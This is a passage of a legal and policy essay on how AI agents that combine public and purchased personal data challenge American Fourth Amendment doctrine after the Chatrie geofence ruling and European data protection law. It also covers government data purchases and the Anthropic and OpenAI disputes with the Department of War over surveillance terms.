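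Her approach doesn't count days, so it avoids the puzzles about how to count them. But it raises a new question about which machines are independent enough. An officer who types a question into an AI agent controls it in one sense but leaves it to work alone in another.

Some of Kerr's puzzles also prove less than he suggests, because courts already accept arbitrary limits. The Supreme Court generally requires a judge to review a warrantless arrest within 48 hours, though nobody thinks the 49th hour is different in kind. Kerr replies that police would exploit any fixed limit on data. Under a seven-day limit, they could ask for six days and 23 hours and then ask again. A rule could count repeated requests about the same person together, but courts would then need another rule for requests by different agencies.

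The practical record gives Kerr more support. His brief reports that lower courts have divided over whether to adopt the theory. He writes that the courts that tried it look back at the evidence and say whether something that felt like a search took place. Kerr filed the brief in support of the government, so this isn't a neutral survey. But the Fourth Circuit's judges had already shown this uncertainty in 2025, when they split seven to seven over whether obtaining two hours of location data was a search.

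### Two hours in Virginia

That case was *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), which the Supreme Court decided on June 29. In 2019, a man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, of $195,000. Cameras showed him apparently talking on a phone beforehand, but the police had no suspect. They obtained a geofence warrant, which orders a company to identify phones in a certain area at a certain time. Google held such data because more than 500 million users had switched on a service called Location History. The service recorded a phone's position about every two minutes, often to within 20 metres, and could estimate which floor of a building the phone was on.

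The police narrowed the candidates in three steps. Google first gave them data without names on 19 users who had been within 150 metres of the credit union in the hour around the robbery. The officers chose nine of these, and Google supplied two hours of movements for each, including movements outside that radius. The officers then chose three, and Google named them, including Okello Chatrie. The second step also showed other people's trips to homes, a school and a hospital.

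The government argued that two hours was too little to count as a search. Five justices disagreed in an opinion by Elena Kagan, and Neil Gorsuch agreed with the result for other reasons.

In the opinion, Kagan first argues that even short records can do harm, because a single trip to a psychiatrist, a criminal defence lawyer or a motel that rents rooms by the hour can reveal something private. With a geofence, police can also choose such a place and see who goes there.

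It then rejects a threshold. The Court had never understood Fourth Amendment protection to begin only when an intrusion "goes too far", a phrase Kagan takes from a case about property regulation. An officer who opens a front door a crack and sees only a rug has still searched the house. In *Katz*, the police had obtained just 18 minutes of recordings. Fourth Amendment protection also can't depend on what the police find, because they don't know that when they start.

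Footnote 9 adds a practical argument against what the Court calls a "grace period". If police could get six hours of data without a warrant, could an officer ask for data from 6 a.m. to noon, and again from 12:30 to 6:30 p.m.? Would the allowance double if state and federal police were both investigating? Kerr had published very similar questions 14 years earlier. His brief urged the Court to reject any distinction between short and long surveillance, and the Court did. He also argued that Chatrie probably had no protection because Chatrie had chosen to switch the service on, but the Court disagreed.

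The court held that the third-party doctrine did not apply. Google had repeatedly prompted users to enable Location History, warned Android users that their devices would not "work correctly" without it, and not made clear how much it would record. More generally, the court wrote that people do not share private information, in the sense that matters for the doctrine, "just by doing the ordinary things cell-phone users do". They use their phones for their own purposes and don't particularly want the company to look.

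The Court did not decide whether the warrant was valid, so the Fourth Circuit must now do so. Justices Jackson and Sotomayor would have held it invalid because it let officers choose whom to examine more closely without going back to a judge.

### From what police take to what they could take

The law firm Stevens & Lee suggests in *Chatrie and the Future of Digital Privacy* that the decision may end the mosaic theory in practice. This seems right for phone location data that police demand from a company. If two hours of data are enough, a court no longer has to decide how many days are too many, and nothing in the opinion suggests that one hour would be different.

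But the opinion has another argument about duration, which depends on accumulation. The Supreme Court says that the time limit on the data matters even less when officials can pick the hours they want from "an all-encompassing database". An officer who knows when the robbery took place loses little by being restricted to two hours. The majority is troubled that the government can reach all of a person's movements, which gives it "a virtual panopticon".

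Under the mosaic theory in *Maynard*, the court asked whether the records the police took were revealing enough. In *Chatrie*, the Court asked mainly whether the collection they came from was revealing, and whether people had truly shared what was in it. If the collection is revealing and people did not truly share its contents, the Fourth Amendment protects every part of it, however small. Aggregation therefore still helps judges decide which collections deserve protection, but they no longer need to measure how much of a collection the police took.

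If Google had deleted each location after two hours, the remarks about psychiatrists and front doors would still apply, but there would be no panopticon. The Court might well have reached the same result, since its reasoning did not depend entirely on the database. It would have had more difficulty, though, explaining why a phone's location differs from the position of a car that an officer follows for two hours. Gorsuch asked that question, and he would have avoided it by treating Location History as Chatrie's own property, like a diary he had left with Google.

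Looking at D also has a drawback, because a company decides what D contains. In his brief, Kerr discusses whether geofence warrants are too broad and warns courts not to be "dazzled by the size of databases" when no human sees most of the contents. He regards their size as a matter of network design. In July 2025 Google moved Location History from its servers to users' devices, and says it can no longer answer geofence warrants for it. Other companies still hold such data. The UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) gives the example of Starbucks, whose app collects customers' precise locations, and concludes that police would normally need a warrant for that data too.

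### The dissent

Alito had argued in *Jones* that tracking a car for weeks was a search, so indifference to accumulated data can't explain his dissent in *Chatrie*. He thinks duration made the difference. In his view, two hours of location data around a credit union fall far short of the complete record that worried the Court in *Carpenter*, and the majority discarded the limits that made that decision tolerable.

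He compares Google to a travel agency that plans a customer's road trips and, by agreement, keeps a record of them for its own business. If a grand jury demanded that record, the customer would traditionally have had no right to object. Chatrie likewise let Google use his data in return for a service. He could have declined the service, as most Google users did, and still had a fully working phone.

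The majority has a fair answer about consent, since few people who tap "yes" on a prompt think they are agreeing to a minute-by-minute record for the police. Its answer to Alito's question about money is weaker. Bank and card records can show which churches and political groups someone supports, and whether they have paid a psychiatrist. Living without a bank card is hardly easier than living without a phone. A year of card payments may reveal much more about Pruitt than two hours of her movements, yet bank records are unprotected under *Miller*. Alito asks whether Amazon purchases, Google searches and Venmo payments would be protected, and notes that a single company may combine several such services.

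Just Security's *Fencing with Fourth Amendment* calls his warnings of upheaval overblown but agrees that the Court has not fully explained why bank records and phone locations differ. The missing explanation matters more when someone combines records, because if courts protect only some types of data, an investigator can often infer the protected fact from the unprotected ones. For example, a card payment at a clinic at 3:10 p.m. shows where the cardholder was at that time.

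Alito also objects that the Court should not have taken the case, because its ruling will probably not help Chatrie. The police relied on a warrant, and courts usually admit evidence that officers obtained in good faith under a warrant, even one later found defective. The UNC School of Government expects the same outcome. His complaint about timing is reasonable, but police who want location data from other companies will still have to follow the ruling.

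Finally, Alito would leave more of the regulation to legislatures, which can write detailed rules about who may combine which records and don't have to wait years for a criminal case to reach them. Kerr similarly feared that a mosaic theory would discourage such laws, but neither argument helps people whose legislature doesn't pass any.

### Forty dossiers

Suppose Joan Pruitt and 39 other people speak at a public meeting against a plan to fence off the reservoir. The fence goes up, and one night somebody cuts it. A detective who has no evidence against any of the speakers gives all 40 names to an AI agent and tells it to find out whatever it can.

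The agent reads race results, school newsletters, property records and forum posts. It also buys commercially available information, the personal data that brokers sell to any buyer, including governments. It does not open private accounts or send any company a legal order. The 40 dossiers cost $4,000, based on the volunteer study's price of $100 each. The detective now knows who runs beside the reservoir after dark, who is deep in debt and who is probably having an affair. The legal question is whether he has conducted a search.

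The public posts pose the least legal difficulty for the detective. *Chatrie* protects information that people did not share in the normal sense of wanting somebody else to see it, but Pruitt wanted other runners to read her posts. She withheld only her name, which the agent inferred from her finishing time. Kerr explains that Fourth Amendment law has traditionally regulated how the police acquire information, not how they analyse it afterwards. Under that approach, if every page was open to the detective, he may draw conclusions from all of them together.

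The law is less clear on data that police buy. *Chatrie* concerned a company that had received a legal demand, and Just Security notes that the decision does not address buying the same information. The detective can say that he did what any advertiser may do, and that a company which collects data for its own reasons is not acting for the police. Laperruque and Ringrose (2026), in *Breaking Down the Implications of the Landmark Chatrie Ruling*, reply that payment should make no difference. If someone who opens a weather app has not really shared her location with its maker, it is hard to see how she shared it with a broker she has never heard of. This seems the better reading of the Court's reasoning, but they too acknowledge that the Court did not address the question, and they doubt that judges will settle it soon.

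Even if they win that argument, the detective can tell the agent to leave out phone locations and buy only shopping records, magazine subscriptions and donor lists. The dossiers will get a little worse, but the agent may still place Pruitt at the reservoir on Tuesdays, because it never needed her phone for that.

A court that followed *Chatrie* would look for a protected collection from which the police had taken something, and it might not find one. The school, the county, the race organizers and the brokers each hold a small part, and most of the parts are public or unprotected. No company holds the revealing collection, because the agent creates it during the search. In the notation above, there is no suitable D until the police have assembled T.

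The dossiers could then count as a search only under a theory that applies to the collection as a whole. *Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle* is the closest precedent, since Baltimore's police also built a revealing record out of things that anyone could see. But it binds courts in only five states, and it concerned images from an aerial camera that the police had deployed, whereas the detective's agent reads what people chose to publish.

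The three tests from *Maynard* and *Jones* are also available, but they react very differently to cheap AI agents:

| Test | What it asks | Effect of cheaper agents |
|---|---|---|
| Ginsburg | Could a stranger have observed the whole? | Less protection, because any stranger can order a dossier |
| Alito | Do people expect the police to do this? | Less protection, once people know that the police do it |
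| Sotomayor | Can the government learn private matters more or less at will? | More protection, because it increasingly can |

Ginsburg's test worked for Jones because nobody would follow a Jeep for a month out of curiosity. AI threatens Pruitt by making facts about her easier to compile, but this would also weaken her legal claim under that test, because a curious stranger might now compile them. A cumulative theory for AI agents would therefore have to resemble Sotomayor's, which is the vaguest of the three because a judge would have to decide how easily the government may learn about a person and which facts count.

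The detective has a strong objection to any such theory. Kerr points out that combining many small facts used to count as good police work, and that officers need to do it to establish probable cause. If they needed probable cause before they could combine anything, many investigations could never begin. A court could address this with a sliding scale, which Kerr mentions as a possibility, requiring only some specific suspicion at first and more as the surveillance continued. Our detective would fail even the lowest requirement for most of his 40 names, because all he has against them is that they spoke at a meeting.

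Kerr's preferred method, treating a particular step as a search every time, might work here too. The step could be instructing an agent to compile a dossier on a named person. It would then make no difference whether the agent found an affair or a list of hobbies, just as opening a front door is a search even if the officer sees only a rug. It would be hard to define the step so that it excludes an officer who searches online for a witness's phone number, because he may use an agent for that too, and it may read 30 pages before it answers.

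Judges would at least have better evidence than they had with human detectives. An agent can log every query, page and purchase, so a court could see what the police combined and in what order. The court could also have the search rerun without one of the sources, to see whether the agent still found Pruitt at the reservoir.

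## European data protection law and the combining of data

European law requires a justification for processing personal data, which means any information about an identifiable person, whether or not it is public. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law since 2018, lists "combination" among the operations that count as processing. So anyone who combines facts about Joan Pruitt needs a justification, even if every fact came from an open web page. An American detective, by contrast, needs no reason for compiling his 40 dossiers unless a court rules that the work is a search.

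### The census judgment

Germany's highest court worked out much of the reasoning in 1983. West Germany was planning a compulsory census that would ask people for their address, religion, main source of income, job and means of travel to work. The census law also let officials use the answers to correct the civil registers and pass individual records to other authorities.

The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the First Senate of 15 December 1983* held that people have a right to "informational self-determination", which lets them decide in principle who may have their data and what it may be used for. The judges thought a fact's intimacy mattered less than how it could be used and what it could be linked to. Computers had made linking easy, and the judges concluded that "it can therefore no longer be assumed that any data is insignificant".

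Kerr accepts the same premise but concludes that courts should not try to decide when collected facts amount to a mosaic. The German court concluded that the state needs a legal basis for every item of data. This rule avoids Kerr's puzzles about when a collection of facts becomes a dossier, but it also regulates a great deal of harmless activity.

The court was also worried about people whose information is never disclosed. Someone who expects the authorities to record who attends a protest may stay at home. The 40 people who spoke up about the reservoir might stay at home too next time.

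The right has limits, because information about a person also describes the society around them and does not belong to them alone. The state may restrict the right for an overriding public interest, under a clear and proportionate law that fixes the purposes for which officials may use the data. The court upheld most of the census. Statisticians cannot list every use in advance, so the court let them collect data for many purposes if they kept it confidential and anonymized it early. But it struck down the transfers of individual records to administrators, including the plan to correct the registers.

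### Police databases

In 2023 the court applied this reasoning to software that searches separate police databases at once. Police in Hesse used such a platform, hessenDATA, thousands of times a year. Hamburg had passed a similar law but had not yet used it. Reuters' *German police use of software to fight crime unlawful, court says* (2023) names the American company Palantir as the software's supplier.

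The Federal Constitutional Court's *Legislation in Hesse and Hamburg regarding automated data analysis* (2023) explains that automated analysis interferes with people's rights in two ways. One is that it reuses data that officers collected for something else, so the rules on purpose limitation apply. Police may reuse data for the same task and to protect the same interests. For a new purpose, they generally need a concrete lead about a crime or danger serious enough to justify collecting the data again.

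The analysis is also an interference of its own, because it can produce knowledge that none of the databases contained and can come close to a full profile. What the police need to justify it depends on how intrusive the law allows it to be:

| Intrusion the law allows | What the analysis must protect | Grounds the police need |
|---|---|---|
| Serious | Life, limb, liberty or something as weighty | An identifiable danger |
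| Less serious | Something of considerable weight | An identifiable danger |
| Less serious | Something particularly weighty | Possibly less than an identifiable danger |
| No deeper insight than slow manual work would realistically give | Whatever the data's original purpose covers | Compliance with the rules on purpose may be enough |

An identifiable danger means, roughly, that specific facts point to a coming harm. Both laws failed because they let police analyse unlimited data by any method without such facts. The court voided Hamburg's law. It left Hesse's in force for a few months, but officers could use it only if they suspected that someone had already committed a particularly serious crime, expected similar crimes, and explained in writing why the data would help.

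The German rule in the last row of the table makes practical obscurity a legal standard. Its baseline is what the police could learn without automation, which doesn't change as AI agents improve. The rule therefore holds up better against cheap AI than Ginsburg's test in *Maynard*, under which people lose protection as strangers become able to compile the same facts.

According to the court, a high error rate makes an analysis more intrusive, and so do the breadth and depth of what it reveals. A system can therefore become more intrusive as it becomes more accurate.

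The detective with 40 names would probably fail this test, because a cut fence threatens nobody's life and no facts point to any of the speakers. But the case concerned data that the police already held, so it does not settle what they may gather from the open web.

### Search results and tax lists

Pruitt's difficulty was that each publisher could truthfully say its own record was right. Mario Costeja González had a similar problem with an old newspaper notice about his debts, which was lawful and accurate. Google argued that he should complain to the newspaper instead.

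In *Google Spain SL v. Agencia Española de Protección de Datos* (2014), the EU Court of Justice held that Google was responsible for its own processing and might have to remove a link even if the page behind it was lawful and stayed online. The court reasoned that a search for someone's name produces "a structured overview" of information about them, from which anyone can build a profile. Without the search engine, people could have connected those pieces only with great difficulty, if at all. Processing can break the law even when the data are true, if they are irrelevant or excessive for its purpose.

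Pruitt can therefore complain to whoever connects the records. An agent that writes a dossier from a name connects far more than a list of links does. But the remedy works less well for agents, because Google can drop a link from the results for a name, while an agent may search afresh each time and find the same fact on another page. The agent's provider could block all questions about Joan Pruitt, but that would also block questions about other people with the same name.

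A Finnish case tested whether republishing public data can be unlawful solely because of the amount published. Finland lets anyone see what people earned and paid in tax, and newspapers print the figures every November. Two companies published the data of 1.2 million people and ran a service that let anyone text a person's name and receive that person's tax details. The authorities forbade them to publish on that scale, and the companies complained to the European Court of Human Rights, which is separate from the EU.

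In *Satakunnan Markkinapörssi Oy and Satamedia Oy v. Finland* (2017), nobody alleged any error in the data. The companies argued that other media had published figures for as many as 150,000 people without trouble, and that each individual "blended in" on a list of hundreds of thousands. That argument would be reasonable for a printed list that people read from top to bottom, but it fails for the text-message service, where a longer list made it more likely that a curious neighbour would find the name he wanted.

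The court found by 15 votes to two that Finland had not violated the companies' freedom of expression (Voorhoof, *Satakunnan Markkinapörssi Oy and Satamedia Oy v. Finland*, 2017). It did find that the proceedings had taken too long (Finland Abroad, *Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights ruled*, 2017). The decision allows a state to stop such mass publication but does not require every state to do so. The case also concerned one kind of fact about many people, rather than a dossier that combines different kinds of fact about one person.

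### Facts that reveal other facts

The GDPR gives extra protection to certain categories of data, including data about health, religion, political opinions and sexual orientation. It prohibits processing such data unless an exception applies, for example if the person has explicitly consented or has clearly made the data public.

In case C-184/20 (2022), the Court of Justice considered a Lithuanian anti-corruption law that required heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their private interests. An ethics commission put the declarations online, including the names of spouses and partners. A partner's name is not on the list of sensitive data, but combined with the name of the person making the declaration, it can reveal that person's sexual orientation. The court held that data which reveal a sensitive trait indirectly, through comparison or deduction, get the same extra protection as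 data on the list.

That is close to a rule about aggregation, but it protects only the listed traits. It would probably cover the affair an agent uncovered from a volunteer's dates, since the list includes a person's sex life, but it would not cover where Pruitt runs on Tuesdays.

### An insurer, a reporter and a stalker

Suppose the reservoir is in Ireland, so that the GDPR applies to the insurer whose agent raised Pruitt's premium because she ran in the dark and then deleted the dossier. The insurer has processed her data even if no human read the dossier.

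Purpose limitation forbids using data in ways incompatible with the purpose for which they were collected. It binds the school more clearly than the insurer, which can say that it collected the newsletter for pricing. But the insurer still needs one of the GDPR's six lawful bases for processing. Pruitt has not consented, so it would probably rely on its "legitimate interests", which justify processing only if the processing is necessary and her interests do not outweigh the insurer's. The insurer should lose, because a family thanked in a school newsletter has no reason to expect the mention to affect their insurance.

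The insurer must normally also tell her within a month that it has obtained data about her and where it got them. Otherwise she has no way of knowing that the dossier existed. Under the GDPR, what the agent did is profiling, the automated evaluation of things like a person's behaviour or movements. If a decision with serious effects is based only on automated processing, she can usually insist that a human review it.

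The accuracy principle does not help her, because the insurer's file was correct. An agent that checked her Tuesday runs against a second source would comply with the principle better. However, an accurate dossier can still be unlawful under the GDPR's other principles. The GDPR is less clear about whether she can challenge the inference itself, and the proposed right to reasonable inferences would fill that gap.

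A reporter who uses an agent to compare a minister's income with his property has much more freedom. The GDPR requires member states to exempt journalism from many of its rules where this is necessary for free expression, though the exemptions differ between countries. The reporter can publish evidence that the minister took bribes, but he could not safely put the agent's whole dossier online, because the Finnish courts held that publishing an entire database was not journalism, even though the companies had collected the data for journalistic purposes. The company that runs the agent may not be able to rely on the reporter's exemption. In *Google Spain*, the court doubted that a search engine processes data solely for journalism.

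A stalker may fall outside the GDPR, which does not apply to an individual's "purely personal or household activity". This exemption is meant for things like address books and family photographs, and the Court of Justice reads it narrowly. The court refused it in 2003 to a Swedish church volunteer who had written about other parishioners on a public website, and in 2014 to a Czech man whose home security camera also filmed the street. A stalker could argue that his case is different because he doesn't publish anything or film anyone. If researching a stranger online is too outward-looking to count as personal, looking up a first date may be too.

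Winning that argument would do little for Pruitt, since she does not know who he is and he would not answer a request to see his file. The provider of his agent is easier to find. The GDPR still applies to companies that supply the means for household processing, although a provider could argue that it only follows its user's instructions. If he runs a downloaded model on his own computer, there may be no provider to pursue.

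### Weak points

European law is also hard to enforce against foreign companies. The ruling in *Google Spain* applied to the American parent company because its Spanish subsidiary sold advertising for it. The GDPR also covers foreign firms that monitor people in the EU, even if they have no subsidiary there, but a regulator cannot easily collect a fine from a firm with no office or assets in the EU. Between 2022 and 2024, authorities in Italy, Greece, France and the Netherlands fined Clearview AI, an American company that built a face-search tool from photographs on the web. The company maintained that European law did not apply to it.

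In Europe, whether a company may combine personal data often depends on whether it has "legitimate interests", which the company first assesses itself. In 2024 the Court of Justice accepted that a Dutch tennis association's interest in earning money by passing members' details to sponsors could count as legitimate, although it suggested that the association might have asked the members first. A company that compiles dossiers can rely on its own assessment for a long time before anyone checks it.

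The rule on indirectly sensitive data has the opposite fault. A surname can suggest ethnicity, a lunch order can suggest religion, and a regular parking space can suggest an illness. As AI gets better at inference, more data can reveal something on the list of sensitive categories. If all such data get the extra protection, a florist will need the same special legal grounds to use a delivery book as a clinic needs to use its files, and people will probably ignore the rule. If the rule covers only intended inferences, an agent's user can say that he asked for everything and had no particular inference in mind. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) complains that regulators have already turned the GDPR into a "law of everything".

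### Changes in progress

The EU's AI Act adds few limits on dossiers. It bans some manipulative systems, using profiling alone to predict that someone will commit a crime, and scraping images indiscriminately to build face databases. It also bans social scoring, which includes treating people badly in one setting because of how they behaved in an unrelated one. The social scoring ban could cover some uses of a dossier, but none of the bans covers compiling one.

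*Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reports that an amending law in force since July raised the number of banned AI practices from eight to ten. The two new bans apply from December 2, 2026, and cover systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent or material depicting child sexual abuse, according to *digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a guide from the Slovenian regulator AKOS. The law also delayed by 16 months the duties for many high-risk systems, including those that screen job applicants or price life and health insurance.

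Changes to the GDPR are still under negotiation. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed narrowing the definition of personal data, so that data would not always count as personal just because somebody could use them to identify a person. White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that member states rejected this change in the position they agreed on October 21, 2026. The narrower definition makes less sense when an AI agent will try to identify a pseudonymous runner for $1 to $4 than it would if few people could do so.

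The member states did accept a rule on AI. A paper from the Council of the EU (2026), their representative body, describes the Commission's version as covering the "development and operation" of AI systems on the basis of legitimate interests. noyb reads the agreed text as a presumption that a company's interest in using AI outweighs people's rights. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) describes the text more cautiously, as allowing AI training where a company has a legitimate interest, with the existing right to object. noyb is campaigning against the change, and a court might read the text more narrowly. But if noyb is right, Pruitt's insurer would be in a stronger legal position using an AI agent than a clerk, whereas the German court treated automation as a reason for stricter rules.

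noyb also says that the text had Germany's support, while Rudl reports that Germany voted against the package, along with Austria and Estonia. The German objections he mentions concern cookie banners and the lack of an impact assessment, so Germany may have had no quarrel with the part about AI. The European Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027, and noyb's *Ranking* (2026) counts more than 1,000 proposed amendments. Parliament and the member states must then agree on a final text.

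## State surveillance built from public and purchased data

The German police software searched records that the police already held. American agencies can also buy personal data without a warrant and store far more than their staff could read. Until recently, the shortage of readers protected people in much the same way as practical obscurity.

Security expert Bruce Schneier's *AI and Mass Spying* distinguishes surveillance from spying. A detective who puts a woman under surveillance reports where she went, whom she met and what she bought, while one who spies on her reports what she said. Phones, payment cards and apps made surveillance cheap because they record people's movements and purchases automatically. Spying stayed expensive because someone still had to listen to the conversations and make sense of them. Schneier predicted in 2023 that AI would remove this limit and that mass spying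 would follow.

He was writing about private conversations, but the need for human readers also protected people who spoke openly. Suppose the 100,000 residents of Joan Pruitt's town each write ten public posts a day, and an analyst takes ten seconds to read one. Reading them all would take about 2,800 hours a day, the full-time work of nearly 350 people. A government could store the posts cheaply and still have little idea what was in them.

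A language model can read the whole collection and answer questions about it. An official could ask who has complained about the reservoir fence, who seems to be organizing the others, and who stopped posting after somebody cut it. As with the phone records in *Carpenter*, he can do this even if he had no interest in these people when they wrote the posts.

James Ball, who helped to report Edward Snowden's 2013 leaks about the NSA, writes in *We're sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia* (2026) that the agency used to collect more data than it could analyse. He thinks the technology to close that gap is already in wide use, so only policy and budgets stand in the way. His article opens with an explicitly hypothetical scenario in which federal agents use purchased data to unmask protesters while AI-run accounts infiltrate their chat groups. Federal agencies do already buy such data.

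### Where the data come from

Officials can read the open web like anyone else, and they can buy commercially available information. Brokers compile this information from public records, loyalty cards, warranty registrations and web browsing. It can include people's incomes, insurance claims and purchases, as well as location data from their phones.

In January 2022 a panel of outside advisers reported on such purchases to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the 18 US intelligence agencies. ODNI released a partly declassified version in June 2023. The report explains that agencies' rules treat information as public if anyone can get it "by subscription or purchase" (ODNI, 2022), so a file of phone movements that anyone can buy counts as public, just as a newspaper does.

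The panel thought this category no longer made sense. After *Carpenter*, police generally need a warrant to get one person's location history from a phone company, yet anyone can buy similar records on millions of Americans. *Chatrie* left that gap open. The panel also noted that when sellers remove the names, buyers can often restore them with other purchased data.

The agencies did not know how much of this data they had. Chris Baumohl (2023), in *ODNI Report on Intelligence Agencies’ Data Purchases Underscores Urgency of Reform*, stresses that they also did not know what types of data they were collecting or what they were doing with it. Earlier attempts to find out from procurement records had failed, perhaps partly because agencies can get data without buying it, for example through a free trial.

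ODNI (2024) later acknowledged that such data can raise significant privacy concerns when combined, even if each item seems unimportant.

Agencies can also get records from each other. In March 2025 President Trump ordered them to remove barriers to sharing unclassified records and to seek access to data from state programmes that receive federal money, with the stated aim of stopping waste and fraud. In April the Internal Revenue Service agreed to give Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) the addresses of some people ICE was trying to deport, and lawsuits followed. Many immigrants had filed tax returns believing that the tax agency would keep their details confidential. Also in April, ICE hired Palantir to build ImmigrationOS, a system that helps officers choose whom to deport and follow their cases.

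The order, the agreement and the contract are all documented. They show officials reusing records for a new purpose, which the German court allows only under strict conditions. Critics also allege that the administration is building a single file on everyone in the country, but the documents do not establish that.

### Anthropic and the Department of War

In 2026 the AI company Anthropic and the US Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) fought publicly over whether the department could use AI to analyse such data. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. Anthropic's terms for the department had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal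 autonomous warfare. But the company could not see what the department asked Claude or enforce the terms by technical means, so it relied on the department's promise to follow them.

In autumn 2025 the department asked for the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two.

On February 26, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that the government may buy detailed records of Americans' movements, browsing and associations without a warrant. He said powerful AI can turn this "scattered, individually innocuous data" into a full picture of anyone's life, automatically and on a huge scale. He thought such surveillance was legal only because the law had not caught up.

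He objected to autonomous weapons for a different reason: he thought they might prove vital one day, but that current AI was too unreliable to run them. A more accurate model would weaken that objection but strengthen his objection to surveillance, because it would produce a more complete picture of each person's life.

Anthropic also raised one concern about reliability in surveillance, telling the department that Claude might end up "collecting more information about U.S. persons than the user intended".

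According to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell responded that mass surveillance of Americans was illegal and that the department had no interest in it. Todd Blanche, a senior Justice Department official, wrote in reply that operational control belonged to the president and the Pentagon, "not a tech company".

Parnell and Amodei seem to disagree about the law, but they may have meant different things by surveillance. If the word covers only what courts call a search, a contract limited to lawful uses already excludes most mass surveillance. But buying a location file and asking Claude about everyone in it may not be a search. If it isn't, the department could do it under a lawful-use clause and still say it was not conducting surveillance.

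Blanche's argument is stronger. Voters can remove a president but not Amodei, and a supplier that can veto lawful work has some power over policy. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the department, said Anthropic's leaders told him that officials would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Joel Thayer, 2026) similarly argues that the department cannot plan around a crucial supplier that reserves control over lawful military uses. But none of this obliges a company to sell, and Amodei had offered to help the department move to another supplier.

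On February 24, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the department's terms. He threatened to label the company a risk to the military's supply chain or to use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without restrictions. Amodei refused, and pointed out that the first threat treated Claude as a danger and the second treated it as essential. On February 27, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. The department formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk on March 3.

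Two courts have since reached opposite results under different laws. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin in California set aside a designation made under a 2010 law about hostile sabotage, finding that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticizing it. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can inspect.

On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate exclusion under a broader 2018 law. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes the reasoning. The majority held that a supplier can be a risk without any bad motive if it might shape a product so that the product fails to do what the department needs. Anthropic shapes Claude every time it trains a new version. The majority also thought the department had excluded the company for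 refusing a contract term, not for its views. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought that the law covered deception and subversion, and that a supplier who openly enforces restrictions does neither. She also warned that any replacement would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

The exclusion under the 2018 law remains in force. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on October 13, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. Samuel Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Neither court was asked to decide, or has decided, whether the government may use AI to combine purchased data about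 Americans.

### OpenAI's terms

OpenAI published the terms of its own deal with the US Department of War on February 28. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *OpenAI’s statement on their agreement with the US Department of War* reproduces parts of them. OpenAI named mass domestic surveillance as one of three red lines, but the contract allowed use for "all lawful purposes", subject to safety and oversight protocols. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the original limit on surveillance mentioned only "private information", so the department could still have used personal data from brokers.

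OpenAI and the department changed this within days. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) quotes the new clause, which rules out "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of Americans, including with commercially acquired personal data. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) adds that the department's intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, cannot use the company's services without a new agreement.

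The revised clause is an improvement because it covers data that anyone can legally buy. But Tech Policy Press' *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal With the Department of Defense* questions the words "intentionally" and "deliberate". Suppose an analyst asks a model to find foreign spies in a file of everyone's movements. He isn't deliberately tracking Pruitt, but the model processes her record with the rest and may flag her Tuesday visits to a reservoir. Whether the clause covers her could depend on what the analyst intended.

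Fortune's *OpenAI’s Pentagon deal raises new questions about AI and mass surveillance* (2026) reports another objection, that the contract relies on existing laws and department policies. The department can change its own policies, so a use that those policies forbid today could later be allowed without any new agreement from OpenAI.

### What a state can do with a true dossier

Ball observes that most critics of mass surveillance have assumed it doesn't work as intended. They worry, for instance, that software will mistake a joke for a threat. Better AI should reduce these error harms, but a government can also do harm with an accurate dossier.

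One way is to enforce minor rules only against people it dislikes. Suppose there are 50 such rules, about permits, tax forms and so on, and each adult has an independent 4% chance of having broken any one of them in a way that records can prove. The chance that an adult has broken at least one is

1 − 0.96⁵⁰ ≈ 0.87

An AI agent could therefore find an offence for about 35 of the 40 people who spoke against the reservoir fence. At $100 a dossier, the search would cost about $114 for each person the government could charge. The charges would all be true, and a court that looked only at the evidence in one case would see nothing wrong. The unfairness is in whom the officials chose to look up. A defendant might prove it by showing that the officials ignored the same offences by other people, but the government holds most of the records she would need.

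The dossiers would also expose people who had never spoken at a meeting or posted anything. Schneier describes searching for pairs of phones that move towards each other, switch off, and come back on an hour later while moving apart, which suggests a secret meeting. A government with access to conversations could also identify the people someone tells secrets to. If each of the 40 speakers has 25 close contacts and few of these overlap, the search reaches nearly 1,000 other people. One might be a council employee who quietly told the protesters when the vote would take place. Even if she was careful about her own posts, she could appear in someone else's phone records.

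Officials can also use what they find as leverage. In 1964 the FBI sent Martin Luther King Jr. a recording from microphones it had planted in his hotel rooms, with an anonymous letter that he understood as urging him to kill himself. The agent in the volunteer study discovered an affair without planting microphones, by comparing dates.

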